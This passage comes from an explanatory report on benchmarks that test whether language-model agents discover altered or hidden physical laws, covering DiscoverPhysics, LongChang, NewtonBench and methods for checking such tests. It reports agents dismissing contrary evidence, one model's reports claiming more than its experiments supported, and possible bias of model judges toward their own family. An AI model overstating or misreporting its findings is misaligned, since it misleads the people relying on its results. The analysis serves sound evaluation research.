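A historical test is less reliable if the training data include text from after the cut-off date. Old texts can contain newer material, such as a modern introduction or footnote, and archives sometimes record the wrong year. Levine and colleagues filtered their collection for anachronisms, yet an earlier version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt as president and listed New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version can give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. The data for the standard version of GPT-1900 also include some later material, so its developers trained another version strictly on texts from before 1900. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* describes this stricter version.

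Modern knowledge can also leak into a model after its main training. Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers while teaching it to follow instructions, and they concede that this made talkie's behaviour less true to its period. The leak could be worse in a test of discovery, because a modern judge that rewarded every step towards relativity would give the model hints.

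Testers look for leaks of later text into the training data by measuring a model's surprise at events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses 2,344 dated events from 1700 to 2025, and historical models show higher surprise for events after their cut-off. But the rise begins slightly before the cut-off, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which presents a classical Chinese model with a cut-off in 1840, found that a rise alone doesn't establish where a model's data end. Other models of old texts also showed a rise, including one whose training collection contained the work used for the test. An average over thousands of events would also miss a handful of leaked sentences, which might be enough to reveal relativity to a model.

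A clean historical model might still be too weak for us to learn much from it. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same computing power, training on old books transcribed by conventional scanning software gave only 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. If a model that can barely write one-line programs fails to discover general relativity, we learn almost nothing about what a stronger model could do with the same evidence.

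## Exploring worlds where the relevant variables are hidden

NewtonBench lists the inputs to a law that the agent doesn't know. Scientists often don't know which variables matter. When nineteenth-century astronomers found Uranus straying from its predicted path, they couldn't have explained it correctly with a better formula for the pull of the known planets. They were missing the position of Neptune, which nobody had yet recognised as a planet.

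An agent that misses a hidden variable may still fit its data well. Suppose 20 visible and 10 invisible particles, all equally strong, attract a probe. From far away, the pull is about 1.5 times that of the visible particles alone. An agent that assumes only the visible particles exist can multiply their strength by 1.5 and predict distant motion accurately. Its error shows up only when a probe passes close to an invisible particle.

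Instructing the agent to find a law also helps it, because the agent then knows there is something to find. Without the instruction, the agent has to notice that something is odd and decide to investigate.

### Twenty-two invented worlds

*DiscoverPhysics*, from May 2026, takes away the list of variables but keeps the instruction. It has 22 simulated worlds of moving particles, half of them kept private. Its published worlds are flat, so ordinary gravity in them falls off as 1/r instead of 1/r². These are some of the changes:

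| World | Hidden rule |
|---|---|
| Screened force | Attraction fades exponentially beyond a certain distance |
| Oscillator | Attraction turns into repulsion and back at regular intervals |
| Dark matter | Ten invisible particles pull on the probes as well as 20 visible ones |
| Three species | Particles belong to three hidden types, one of which repels |
| Ether | Space itself pushes everything in one direction |
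| Extra dimension | The force follows 1/r² close to its source and 1/r farther away |

A session works as follows:

1. The agent places test particles, choosing their positions, speeds and charges and the times at which to measure them.
2. The simulator moves the particles under the hidden law and returns their positions and velocities, with random errors of about 5% in the positions.
3. If the agent has a formula in mind, it can have a program fit the formula's constants to the data so far.
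4. After at most 16 rounds, the agent submits an explanation in words and a Python program that predicts motion.

The prompt warns that the laws may differ from real ones, but it doesn't mention the form of the force or the possibility of hidden particles.

An agent passes if its program predicts the paths of new particles with a normalised error below 0.1 and its explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanation against a human-written rubric. To earn full marks for the screened force, the explanation must say that the force fades exponentially, give roughly the right distance at which the fading sets in, and correctly describe the roles of the two particles' properties.

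The condition on prediction is looser than it sounds. The normalised error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the true positions, so a value of 0.1 allows a typical error of about 32% (√0.1) of the typical spread in position. The condition on explanation is therefore often harder to meet.

### Two attempts at the oscillator

In the oscillator world, a fixed particle acts on a probe with the acceleration

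a = −0.8 × (p₁/p₂) × cos(πt/2)/r,

where p₁ is the strength of the fixed particle, p₂ is the probe's inertia, r is the distance between them and t is the time. A negative value means attraction. The force is strongest at t = 0, vanishes at t = 1, becomes an equally strong repulsion at t = 2 and is back where it began at t = 4.

An agent can discover this only if it waits long enough. At t = 0.1 the cosine is still 0.988, so the force has weakened by about 1%, far too little to detect above the noise. A static 1/r attraction would fit such measurements almost perfectly.

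*DiscoverPhysics* describes two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 in this world that differed only in their random seed. In the successful run, the model noticed in its first results that the probes' velocities oscillated. It measured over much longer times in the second round, concluded in the third that the force depended on time, and checked a fit in the fourth before submitting the right law.

In the other run, the model guessed a 1/r force from the early part of the motion and chose very short experiments to confirm it. In the third round, a request to fit the formula failed with an error. The model then measured over even shorter times and submitted the static law in the fifth round, with 11 rounds unused. Every experiment after the first tested the formula where it was almost certain to work.

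### What the models found

*DiscoverPhysics* tested 11 models five times in each world. The table gives the results for five of them.

| Model | Average explanation score | Normalised error | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 0.01 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.002 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 0.1 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
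| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 0.8 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 6.7 | 0.9% | 4.5% |

The other six models each passed at most 9.1% of the worlds, and four passed none. The paper's summary that the strongest agents pass about half of the worlds therefore applies to only one model, with five attempts. All of these models now have successors, and the tests used default reasoning settings, which may have lowered the scores, according to the paper.

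The models failed most consistently when part of the world was hidden. Neither Claude Opus 4.7 nor GPT-5.5 passed the three-species world in any of its five attempts, and all ten submissions gave every particle the same strength. In the dark-matter world, neither model proposed invisible particles in any run. Claude Opus 4.7 increased the strength of the visible ones, much like the agent in the example above, while GPT-5.5 added a general pull towards the centre or made the visible particles follow fixed paths.

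### Good predictions, poor explanations

*DiscoverPhysics* notes that the best predictor, GPT-5.5, was not the best explainer. The average explanation scores are weak evidence for this, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 differ by 0.02 and each score has a standard error of 0.03. A count of attempts is more convincing. GPT-5.5 met the prediction condition in 64% of attempts in the 11 public worlds, compared with 45% for Claude Opus 4.7, but Claude Opus 4.7 passed more often when explanations also counted, at least across all 22 worlds.

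In four of its five attempts at a world with an inverse-square attraction, GPT-5.5 identified the correct force but failed the prediction test. One of the test particles passed through the centre, where 1/r² becomes infinite, and the model's programs couldn't handle it. One program placed the particle at x = −252. These programming errors don't show whether the model understood the force.

The opposite case, in which a model predicts accurately but gives a flawed explanation, is harder to judge. In another world, the designers defined the force through a "fractional Laplacian", a modified form of the equation for ordinary gravity. Qwen3.5 submitted an inverse-square law, and its predictions were almost perfect, with an average squared error of 0.0005. The judge gave the explanation 5 out of 10 because it described a standard force and missed the fractional operator.

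But in a flat world, a fractional Laplacian with an exponent of one half produces exactly an inverse-square force, with a constant of 1/(2π), or about 0.159. The paper's appendix gives the same analytic value for this world, and Qwen3.5 estimated it at 0.16. The model therefore probably found the right force and lost marks for not naming the mathematics behind it. A gap between the prediction and explanation scores can come from the rubric as well as from the model.

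Models' explanations can also be better than their predictions. *SCIGAME* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested models on real and altered laws and scored their formulas and explanations separately. Models could correctly describe how each input affects the result and still submit a formula that gave wrong numbers. Unlike *DiscoverPhysics*, *SCIGAME* names the variables in advance, so this gap appears even when no variables are hidden.

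### Do the agents choose good experiments?

To test whether agents benefited from choosing their own experiments, *DiscoverPhysics* also ran sessions in which the simulator picked the particles' starting conditions at random. The agent still saw the results and proposed laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments. The open models did about equally well either way, so their choices were apparently no better than random ones.

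The two leading models also used extra rounds differently. GPT-5.5 gave better explanations than Claude Opus 4.7 when limited to 2, 4 or 8 rounds. Its explanations and pass rate stopped improving after 4 rounds, though its predictions kept getting more accurate. Claude Opus 4.7 improved on all three measures up to 16 rounds, where its explanations overtook GPT-5.5's. *DiscoverPhysics* interprets these results as a sign that GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants.

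Letting a model choose its own experiments can even lower its success rate. Zhao and colleagues tested models on altered versions of recently published laws, either giving them four preset experiments or letting them choose their own. When the models chose, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 9.7% to 16.7%, but GPT-5.6 Terra's fell from 8.3% to 1.4%. Each condition had 72 runs, so each change amounts to about five runs. The models that chose their own experiments also decided when to stop, so Terra may simply have stopped too soon.

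### A room with no task

LongChang, the framework in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (October 2026), also removes the instruction. It places an agent in a simulated room with a few coloured balls and boxes, and the prompt begins "Explore freely and report what you learn." The agent can push, throw, hold and release objects, and it can design its own apparatus, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform. It has up to 100 turns and can stop at any time.

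Fourteen scenes each have one altered law, and one control scene has ordinary physics. In one altered scene heavier objects fall more slowly, and in another no object can exceed a certain speed. Some of the rules are less like physical laws. In one scene two balls swap colours when they touch, and in another the red and blue balls jump at every third contact. An agent that misses a rule like the third-contact jump has failed to spot a pattern, but it may still understand mechanics.

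A report counts as a discovery only if another language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, judges it both *correct* and *supported*. A report is correct if it identifies the altered law, including the objects it affects and the conditions that trigger it. It is supported if the recorded experiments justify all of its claims.

| Model | Correct | Supported | Discovery | Average turns used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
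| GPT-6 Astra | 19.0% | 97.6% | 16.7% | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 0% | 0% | 86 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 7.1% | 0% | 0% | 42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0% | 38.1% | 0% | 37 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 19.0% | 0% | 11 |

The six other models made no discoveries. The percentages are consistent with three runs of each scene, so GPT-6 Astra's 16.7% would be 7 discoveries in 42 runs, a small sample for estimating a rate. The judge comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, the only model that made any discoveries.

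Claude Opus 5 identified the altered law almost as often as GPT-6 Astra, but none of its reports passed the check on evidence. The check applies to every claim in a report, so longer reports are more likely to fail, and failing doesn't mean the model was guessing. If a report makes 20 claims and each has a 90% chance of being sound, the report has only a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of passing. A short, cautious report that mentions nothing unusual passes much more easily, which may be how Gemini 3.7 Flash got 19% after only 11 turns. Still, the fact that no reports passed shows that Claude Opus 5 regularly claimed more than its experiments had established.

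By contrast, nearly everything GPT-6 Astra reported was supported, but it often found only part of the law. In a scene where red balls attract each other, it established in one report that the two balls it had tested attracted each other, but not how the force depended on distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

### Noticing, testing and stopping

The best run in LongChang took place in a scene where a constant force drives the red ball north, but any push or throw pauses the force for ten seconds. GPT-6 Astra was holding the blue ball, ready for a collision test, when the red ball started to move by itself. The model put off the test, measured the delay and checked whether pushing the blue ball would also reset the delay, which led it to the law. Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart in the same scene but carried on with its original plan.

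GPT-6 Astra also chose a good test in the colour scene. After two collisions between a red and a blue ball, each ball had changed colour and then changed back. Either the balls exchanged colours when they collided, or each collision flipped both balls between red and blue regardless of the other's colour. The model then collided two red balls, which should both stay red if they exchange colours and both turn blue if they flip. They stayed red, which indicated that the balls exchange colours.

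The researchers then changed GPT-6 Astra's conditions one at a time:

| Change | Discovery rate before | Discovery rate after |
|---|---|---|
| Task to find altered laws, with a clue about the scene | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| 500 turns instead of 100 | 16.7% | 14.3% |
| No building of apparatus | 16.7% | 4.8% |

The first result suggests that noticing the anomaly was only part of the difficulty. Even when the model was told to look for altered laws and given a clue about the scene, it failed in more than 70% of runs. The extra turns made no difference because the model stopped on its own after about 40 turns under either limit, sometimes with questions still open.

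The effect of apparatus is harder to explain. GPT-6 Astra successfully built something in only 11 of its 45 explorations, including those in the control scene, so the comparison shows the value of being able to build apparatus, not of any particular device. The comparison is also based on about five discoveries.

In the control scene, the judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports from all models (36.1%). Some of these were unsupported explanations of ordinary events rather than false alarms about altered laws. For example, DeepSeek's Flash model attributed a ball's longer travel on a grey tile to lower friction. But the ball was already moving before each push, so a difference in starting speed could have caused the same result.

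All three control reports from GLM-5.3 and all three from Kimi K3 were rejected, while none from GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 were. Claude Opus 5's result on the controls counts in its favour, because a model that reported an anomaly in every scene would sometimes be right about the altered ones by luck.

### Four stages, tested separately

*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, from July 2026, divides the work into four stages to show where reasoning breaks down, which a discovery rate doesn't show. The model induces rules from 10 to 12 everyday descriptions of events (induction), rewrites them so that someone else could apply them (formulation), predicts what will happen in new situations (prediction), and looks for errors in its own work (review). Each stage runs in a fresh session and passes on only its final text. The prompts never state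 the world's law, and the model can't run experiments.

The study is small. Its only author, Dong Zhang, ran three models five times in each of three worlds, 45 trials in all. He describes the results as patterns in those trials rather than statistical findings. Models passed 6 of 15 trials in the world where force equals mass times velocity, 6 of 15 in Aristotle's mechanics and none of 15 in Decay World.

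The two scores of 6 have different causes. In the first world, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually failed at induction because it reintroduced F = ma. Claude Opus 4.7 failed two trials at formulation. GPT-5.5 passed induction, formulation and prediction every time but failed three trials because its rules were redundant or poorly organised. Without the organisation requirement, 9 of the 15 trials would have passed. In Aristotle's mechanics, the rules were always organised well enough, and the models failed because they reintroduced modern ideas.

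Some of those failures are partly about vocabulary. The prompts banned words such as "density", and one Claude trial lost marks for calling some bodies "denser". Someone could think consistently in Aristotle's terms and still call a body "denser".

In Decay World, every measured quantity in a closed system shrinks by 1% per second. A weight on a spring that starts with a swing of 10 cm is down to 3.7 cm after 100 seconds. Of the models' 60 numerical predictions, 37 were right and the other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size. Predicting the direction was a weak test, because the basic rule of this world is that things shrink. The models most often got the size wrong because they assumed that energy decays by 1% per second. Since the energy of a spring depends on the square of its swing, that assumption would leave the weight swinging by about 6 cm instead of 3.7 cm.

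The review stage is the most relevant to agents that decide when to stop experimenting. Thirty trials contained an error in one of the first three stages, and in 22 of them the model's review reported no errors. An agent that misses its own errors this often has little reason to run another experiment.

### Missing understanding or poor habits?

Many of these failures look like poor habits of inquiry. *DiscoverPhysics* cites an analysis by Ríos-García and colleagues, which found that agents reasoning in eight scientific fields ignored evidence in 68% of cases, even when they reached the right answer. In one dark-matter run, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration near the particles that was 6.7 times as large as its law allowed, and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion.

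Claude Opus 4.7's successes support the same conclusion. It passed 11 of the 22 worlds at least once and 26.4% of all its attempts, so it must have passed about half of its attempts in those 11 worlds. It had the same knowledge and tools in the attempts it failed there, so the difference must have come from what it did in each session.

*DiscoverPhysics* also used Claude Opus 4.7 to read the record of each public-world run that failed the prediction condition and assign the failure a main cause. The table combines the paper's seven categories of cause into three.

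| Main cause | Claude Opus 4.7 (30 runs) | GPT-5.5 (20 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Uninformative experiments, dismissed signals, ignored fits or early stopping | 17 | 3 |
| Faulty program | 7 | 8 |

By this count, more than half of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from how it investigated, while most of GPT-5.5's came from not having the right idea or from problems with its code. But one of the two models under study classified the failures, and it had to choose a single cause for each even when several applied.

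*ULTRADISCOVERY* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better habits are enough for an agent to succeed in a world with a hidden entity. The opening lesson wrongly teaches that every visible object is a separate individual. Several objects can share one hidden individual and take turns acting for it, which eventually brings the whole world to a standstill. An agent has 200 actions to work out why, and must then predict three instrument readings after an event it hasn't seen.

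When nobody told them about the hidden individuals, eleven models gave up the theory they had been taught in an average of 46.1% of their runs, but none proposed such individuals in its place. Li and colleagues then had five models keep rival explanations and look for tests that could refute them. The number of runs without any intervention fell from 18 of 39 to 5 of 39, but the models made only about 0.25 more of the world's 18 possible findings on average, a gain that could be due to chance.

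The model still failed to predict the three readings exactly when Li and colleagues gave it the complete record of a successful investigation in a single prompt. It couldn't stop too early or choose a bad experiment, so the failure must lie in how it interpreted the evidence. Even GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, working in their makers' own software, never suggested that the hidden individuals existed unless they were told about them.

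I think poor habits explain much of the failure when the answer is an unusual formula for visible things, as in the oscillator world, but less of it when the answer requires a new kind of object. In those cases, models often detect that the old theory is wrong, but extra tests don't supply the missing idea. The two causes are also hard to separate in practice, because an agent that has never considered invisible particles has no reason to design an experiment to look for them and will treat a strange reading as noise.

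It is also unclear how well people would do, because LongChang involved no human participants. Li and colleagues say they would need human volunteers to calibrate the difficulty of their world.

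## How the tests themselves are checked

In one of the invented worlds in *DiscoverPhysics*, a model probably found the right force but lost half its marks for not naming the operator behind it. If this happened often, the score would depend on vocabulary as well as physics. A test's *construct validity* is how well it measures the ability it claims to measure. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1950s because they had the same problem measuring intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly.

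A test can give repeatable scores without measuring whether a model understands physical laws, just as a ruler gives nearly the same reading each time it measures a physicist's height but doesn't measure how much physics she knows. No single experiment can establish construct validity, meaning that the test measures what it is meant to measure, so testers look for specific ways a score could mislead.

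### Can anyone solve the task?

Zheng and colleagues give a mathematical proof that an agent can solve every NewtonBench task in a finite number of experiments. It relies on five assumptions:

- The measurements contain no noise.
- The agent can work back from what it observes to the output of the hidden law.
- The agent can choose the inputs to that law freely within some range.
- The law belongs to a finite list of possible forms.
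- Some finite set of experiments distinguishes all the forms on the list and fixes their constants.

The agent then runs that set of experiments and checks whether each form has constants that match every result. Only one form will fit. For example, if the list contained only inverse-square and inverse-cube gravity, measurements at two distances would be enough to tell them apart.

The last assumption includes much of what the proof is supposed to show. The proof also sets no limit on the number of experiments, although real agents have a limited number of turns. The proof is most useful as a list of mistakes for designers to avoid. For example, a system that reported only the size of a force would violate the second assumption, because the agent couldn't tell attraction from repulsion.

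With noise, the question becomes how many measurements a perfect experimenter would need. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Observable-Specific Validity Tests for Scientific AI*, work this out for a simple case. A quantity y equals either x or x/(1 + x), the experimenter chooses x between 0.02 and 1, and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation σ of 0.3. If Δ is the difference between the two predictions, an experimenter who wants to be 95% sure of the right rule in 95% of attempts needs about

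20.94 × σ²/Δ²

measurements, rounded up. At x = 1 the predictions are 1 and 0.5, so 8 measurements are enough. At x = 0.05 they are 0.05 and 0.0476, and the experimenter needs 332,510.

A designer could do a similar calculation for every hidden law and set the budget accordingly. For SciLaws, it would show whether the fourteen models that missed the new part of the Beer–Lambert law had enough queries to find it.

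An oracle, such as the simple learner that was given the true state in the orbit experiments, is a more direct check. But its success shows only that the task can be solved with the information the oracle was given.

### Simple programs as baselines

A task may also be solvable without the ability it is meant to test. Testers check for this by scoring a *baseline*, a method that clearly lacks the ability. In SciLaws, for example, a program that always submitted the published formula would outscore half the models on structure.

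A baseline can also show when differences between poor scores mean little. In *DiscoverPhysics*, a program that placed every particle at the average position would have a normalised error of about 1. Five of the eleven models did worse than this on average, including GPT-5.4 with 6.7 and Llama 3.3 with 14.1. The comparison is a little unfair, since the program would need to know the average in advance. But it suggests that many of these models' submitted laws predicted positions far from the true ones, so an error of 3 isn't much better evidence of understanding than an error of 7.

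NewtonBench lacks an obvious baseline, conventional symbolic regression. Zheng and colleagues left it out because it can't handle their systems of linked equations. That is a good reason for two-thirds of the tasks, but in the other 108 the agent measures the law directly, and a program could fit formulas to a fixed set of experiments. Many of the laws become linear when you take logarithms, so such a program might do very well. Without its score, we can't tell how far GPT-5's 92% on the easy laws exceeds what curve fitting alone would achieve.

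### Leaked and remembered answers

Zheng and colleagues tested for recall by withholding the data from problems in an older benchmark, LSR-Transform, which disguises textbook formulas by rewriting them, for instance by solving for a different variable. One problem asks for the mass of an oscillator, given its average energy E, amplitude x, driving frequency ω and natural frequency ω₀. The model is supposed to find the formula from a table of measurements. Without the table, o4-mini rearranged the textbook formula for the energy into the correct answer, m = 4E/[x²(ω² + ω₀²)].

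GPT-4.1 solved 35% of the problems this way, compared with 2% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 7% for GPT-4o-mini. The problems were the same, but newer models were better at recalling the original formulas and rearranging them. A test that is hard to solve by recall when it is released can therefore become easier to solve that way as models improve, even if no one leaks the answers.

Every model scored zero on NewtonBench when given no data. This is good evidence that the models of 2025 couldn't recall or guess the altered laws. But the paper's appendix lists all the laws, so a model trained after October 2025 may have read them. Testers would have to repeat this no-data check for each new model.

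The 11 private worlds in *DiscoverPhysics* offer longer protection against leakage into training data. If later models improve much more on the public worlds than on the private ones, leakage is a likely cause. The private worlds can still leak, because researchers can request access to them and testing a commercial model means sending each session to the company that runs it.

### Human scores under the same conditions

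Human scores help show whether models fail a test because it is hard or because it is flawed. On the video test IntPhys 2, the best model scored 57.5%. People scored 96%, so the clips must contain enough information to answer correctly.

Most discovery tests lack a comparison with human scores. The main results for NewtonBench and *DiscoverPhysics* cover only language models, so nobody knows whether Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate of 26.4% is better or worse than a physicist's. Human scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, don't settle this, because GPQA tests knowledge rather than the ability to discover. People with doctorates in the subject score 65–74% on it, and the leading models score over 90%.

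It's unclear what "the same conditions" would mean for people. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, the model reads lists of coordinates and speeds for the balls and boxes in a simulated room called LongChang. A person might easily miss a ball drifting north in those lists but would see it at once when watching the room. A human study should therefore include both versions. If people found the laws by watching but not by reading, the format would explain part of the difficulty.

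### Checking the judge

The language model that judges NewtonBench formulas agreed with human experts 98.3% of the time, but how good this is depends on the mix of right and wrong formulas. Only 5.3% of GPT-4.1's submissions were right, so a judge that rejected everything would agree with the official marks on nearly 95% of them. Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

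where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If half the formulas are right, an agreement of 98.3% gives κ = 0.97. If only 5% are right, it gives κ = 0.82. Even a good judge also makes very low scores hard to interpret, because a few wrong formulas that it mistakenly accepts could account for a score of 1%.

Judges may also favour models from their own family. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Claude Opus 4.6 marks the explanations, and Claude Opus 4.7 got the highest score. *DiscoverPhysics* points out that the judge scored GPT-5.5's explanations higher when agents had only 2, 4 or 8 rounds. This rules out a very large bias but not a small one. If the judge added 0.05 to the score of every Claude explanation, Claude Opus 4.7's lead of 0.02 after 16 rounds would be entirely due to the judge. GPT-5.5 could still lead with fewer rounds if its true advantage there was more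 than 0.05. The paper also cites GPT-5.5's lower prediction error, but a program calculates that error, so it isn't evidence about the judge. The paper recommends averaging over several judges.

LongChang used no human annotation, so its results depend on a judge that nobody checked against experts. GPT-6 Astra, the only model that made any discoveries, reviews every piece of apparatus before an agent can install it. Astra failed in 48% of its own building attempts, the lowest failure rate of the twelve models. Its designs may have been better, but a reviewer could also be more likely to accept designs like its own. A second reviewer from another company would help settle this.

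### Do different tests agree?

If two tests measure the same ability, models that do well on one should do well on the other. This correlation alone is weak evidence, because stronger models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on two tests of physical discovery should also correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on an unrelated test, such as spelling.

I know of no large study that compares the discovery tests in this way. The best evidence comes from an experiment with a different purpose, reported in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026). It tested three models on NewtonBench, the public worlds of *DiscoverPhysics*, and ActiveSciBench-Chem, where the task is to find the laws of enzyme reactions. The table shows the results with a plain agent, which alternates between reasoning and acting.

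| Model | NewtonBench accuracy | *DiscoverPhysics* explanation score | Enzyme law accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 66.5% | 0.41 | 69.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 0.30 | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 0.54 | 87.7% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash was the best of the three models on *DiscoverPhysics* and the worst on NewtonBench, although both tests require models to work out altered physical laws. The three models ranked in the same order on *DiscoverPhysics* and the chemistry test, but three models can be ranked in only six ways, so the rankings from two unrelated tests would match by chance one time in six. Gemini 3.7 Flash's chemistry prompt also included a clarification that the other models didn't get. The table justifies studying the question with many more models but doesn't answer it.

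It would be even stronger evidence if test scores agreed with success on new tasks. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* reports a similar comparison. GPT-6 Astra had discovery rates of 67% and 33% in two scenes, but 0% in three new scenes derived from them. In one new scene, two balls repel each other, and any push or throw pauses the repulsion for ten seconds. The model found the repulsion but missed the pause.

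With three runs per scene, this would be 3 discoveries in 6 runs compared with none in 9. But the comparison isn't fair, because the new scenes came from runs in which Astra had succeeded, and the designer meant them to be harder. A proper test of transfer would use equally difficult scenes, chosen before anyone knew where the model would do well.

### What 7 discoveries in 42 runs can show

GPT-6 Astra's overall discovery rate in LongChang was 16.7%, which corresponds to 7 of 42 runs. Another 42 runs would probably give a somewhat different number. A common way to express this uncertainty is the 95% Wilson interval,

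[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96. For p = 7/42 and n = 42, the result is 0.195 ± 0.111, or about 8% to 31%. The other eleven models made no discoveries. For 0 of 42, the interval runs from 0% to about 8%, so a model that found nothing could still have a true rate of several per cent. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives an interval of zero width in that case, as if 42 failures proved that the model could never succeed.

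The Wilson formula assumes independent runs, but these come from 14 scenes with three runs each. A scene that is easy for a model once will probably be easy again. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scene and ρ measures, from 0 to 1, how alike runs of the same scene are.

| Similarity of runs in the same scene (ρ) | Effective number of runs | Interval for a rate of 16.7% | Upper limit when there are no discoveries |
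|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42 | 8% to 31% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 21 | 6% to 37% | 15% |
| 1 | 14 | 5% to 43% | 22% |

The wider intervals are the right ones for predicting how Astra would do in new scenes of the same kind. Its rate in these 14 scenes is more certain. A separate batch of runs with the same turn limit also gave 16.7%, and a batch with five times the limit gave 14.3%. More repeats would make the rate for these scenes still more precise, but we would need to test more scenes to learn much about how Astra does in others.

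The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between conditions. Astra's rate rose to 28.6% with an explicit task and a clue, which amounts to about five extra discoveries. Even if the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance roughly one time in five.

### The score belongs to the whole system

Yu and colleagues ran their experiment to test EpiCompass, a *scaffold*, meaning software that organises a model's work without changing the model. They published it in November 2026. It works like this:

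1. After each experiment, a program compares every hypothesis so far with all the data and marks each result as supporting it, conflicting with it or neutral.
2. The model reads these marks and gives each hypothesis a degree of belief, with a total of 1.
3. The software lists what remains open, such as results that no hypothesis explains and inputs that the agent has never varied.
4. When the model wants to propose a new hypothesis, it writes four and picks one.
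5. The first time it submits an answer, it sees the whole record and can revise the answer, experiment further or confirm it.

Suppose an agent's hypothesis is that gravity follows an inverse-square law, and it has measured forces of 0.8 at distance 1 and 0.1 at distance 2. The hypothesis predicts 0.2 at distance 2, so the software would mark the second measurement as a conflict and keep showing it to the agent. An agent without the software might forget or dismiss the conflict.

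On NewtonBench, EpiCompass raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 46.6% to 60.9%, Gemini 3.7 Flash from 37.7% to 53.0% and Muse Glimmer from 66.5% to 72.1%. Yu and colleagues give no error margins, but each Gemini score comes from 972 runs, so gains of 14 or 15 points are very unlikely to be due to chance. Muse Glimmer's gain, from 648 runs, is less certain.

The results on *DiscoverPhysics* are more mixed. EpiCompass cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's prediction error from 0.121 to 0.012, but the model's explanation score fell from 0.54 to 0.51. The pass rates come from only 33 runs for each model and method, so Flash-Lite's rise from 0% to 3% reflects a single passing run.

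"Flash-Lite scores 46.6%" is therefore an incomplete description, because the score depends on the prompt, tools, budget and judge as well as the model. Yu and colleagues also changed the judge to Google's Gemini 4 Argon for both physics tests, so their figures aren't directly comparable with those in the original papers.

The higher score with EpiCompass is the relevant one if the test is meant to show what an AI system can discover. But EpiCompass makes the test unsuitable for checking whether a model notices that its data contradict its theory, because a program now does much of that work.

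### What a final answer leaves out

Two agents can receive the same mark after very different investigations. The heat Q needed to warm an object is normally mcΔT, where m is the mass, c the specific heat and ΔT the rise in temperature. One NewtonBench task altered this law so that Q depends on c to the power 2.5. Zheng and colleagues show a run in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a tool for running code, compared its measurements with the ordinary law. The measured heat was 2.76 times the predicted heat at c = 2 and about 1,015 times at c = 100.

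The ratio grew 368-fold while c grew 50-fold, and log 368/log 50 = 1.51, so the law needs about 1.5 more powers of c. Gemini instead tried whole-number powers, found that none fitted, and submitted Q = mcΔT, which its own data had ruled out. It scored zero, as it would have without running any experiments. In another run without the tool, the same model found the exponent of 2.5 by hand.

An agent can also reach a correct answer while using evidence poorly. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents ignored evidence in 68% of their reasoning records and gave up a belief because the evidence refuted it in only 26%, as *DiscoverPhysics* reports. If half the runs in such a set ended in correct answers, at least 18% of all runs would combine a correct answer with ignored evidence. An agent that succeeds this way may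 fail when the familiar answer is wrong.

The size of the problem depends on how researchers define it. Yu and colleagues analysed 243 NewtonBench runs of the plain agent with Flash-Lite. In 25% of the runs, the agent made claims that its own data didn't support, and in 16% it recognised a conflict but didn't revise its belief. EpiCompass lowered these rates to 20% and 10%. Such studies also rely on what the agent wrote, which may not match the computation that produced its answer.

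### Separate validity tests for separate quantities

A single score can also hide the fact that a model is right about one quantity and wrong about another. Nee and colleagues, whose paper dates from October 2026, propose testing each *observable*, or measurable quantity, separately. The tester states in advance the reference model, the range of conditions, the transformations or interventions to try and the largest acceptable error. For an observable Q, the error is

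e = |Q_predicted − Q_reference|/s,

where s is a scale also chosen in advance.

One example is a weight on a spring with very strong friction. Someone pulls the weight to position 1 and lets go. Because friction dominates, a simple approximation ignores the weight's inertia and gives its position as e^(−τ), where τ is time in suitable units. With a small amount of inertia (0.05 in scaled units), the predicted position is off by at most 0.04, which is within a tolerance of 0.05. But the approximation gives the weight an initial speed of 1, when it actually starts at rest. A test that checked only positions would miss this error, which stays the same however small the inertia is.

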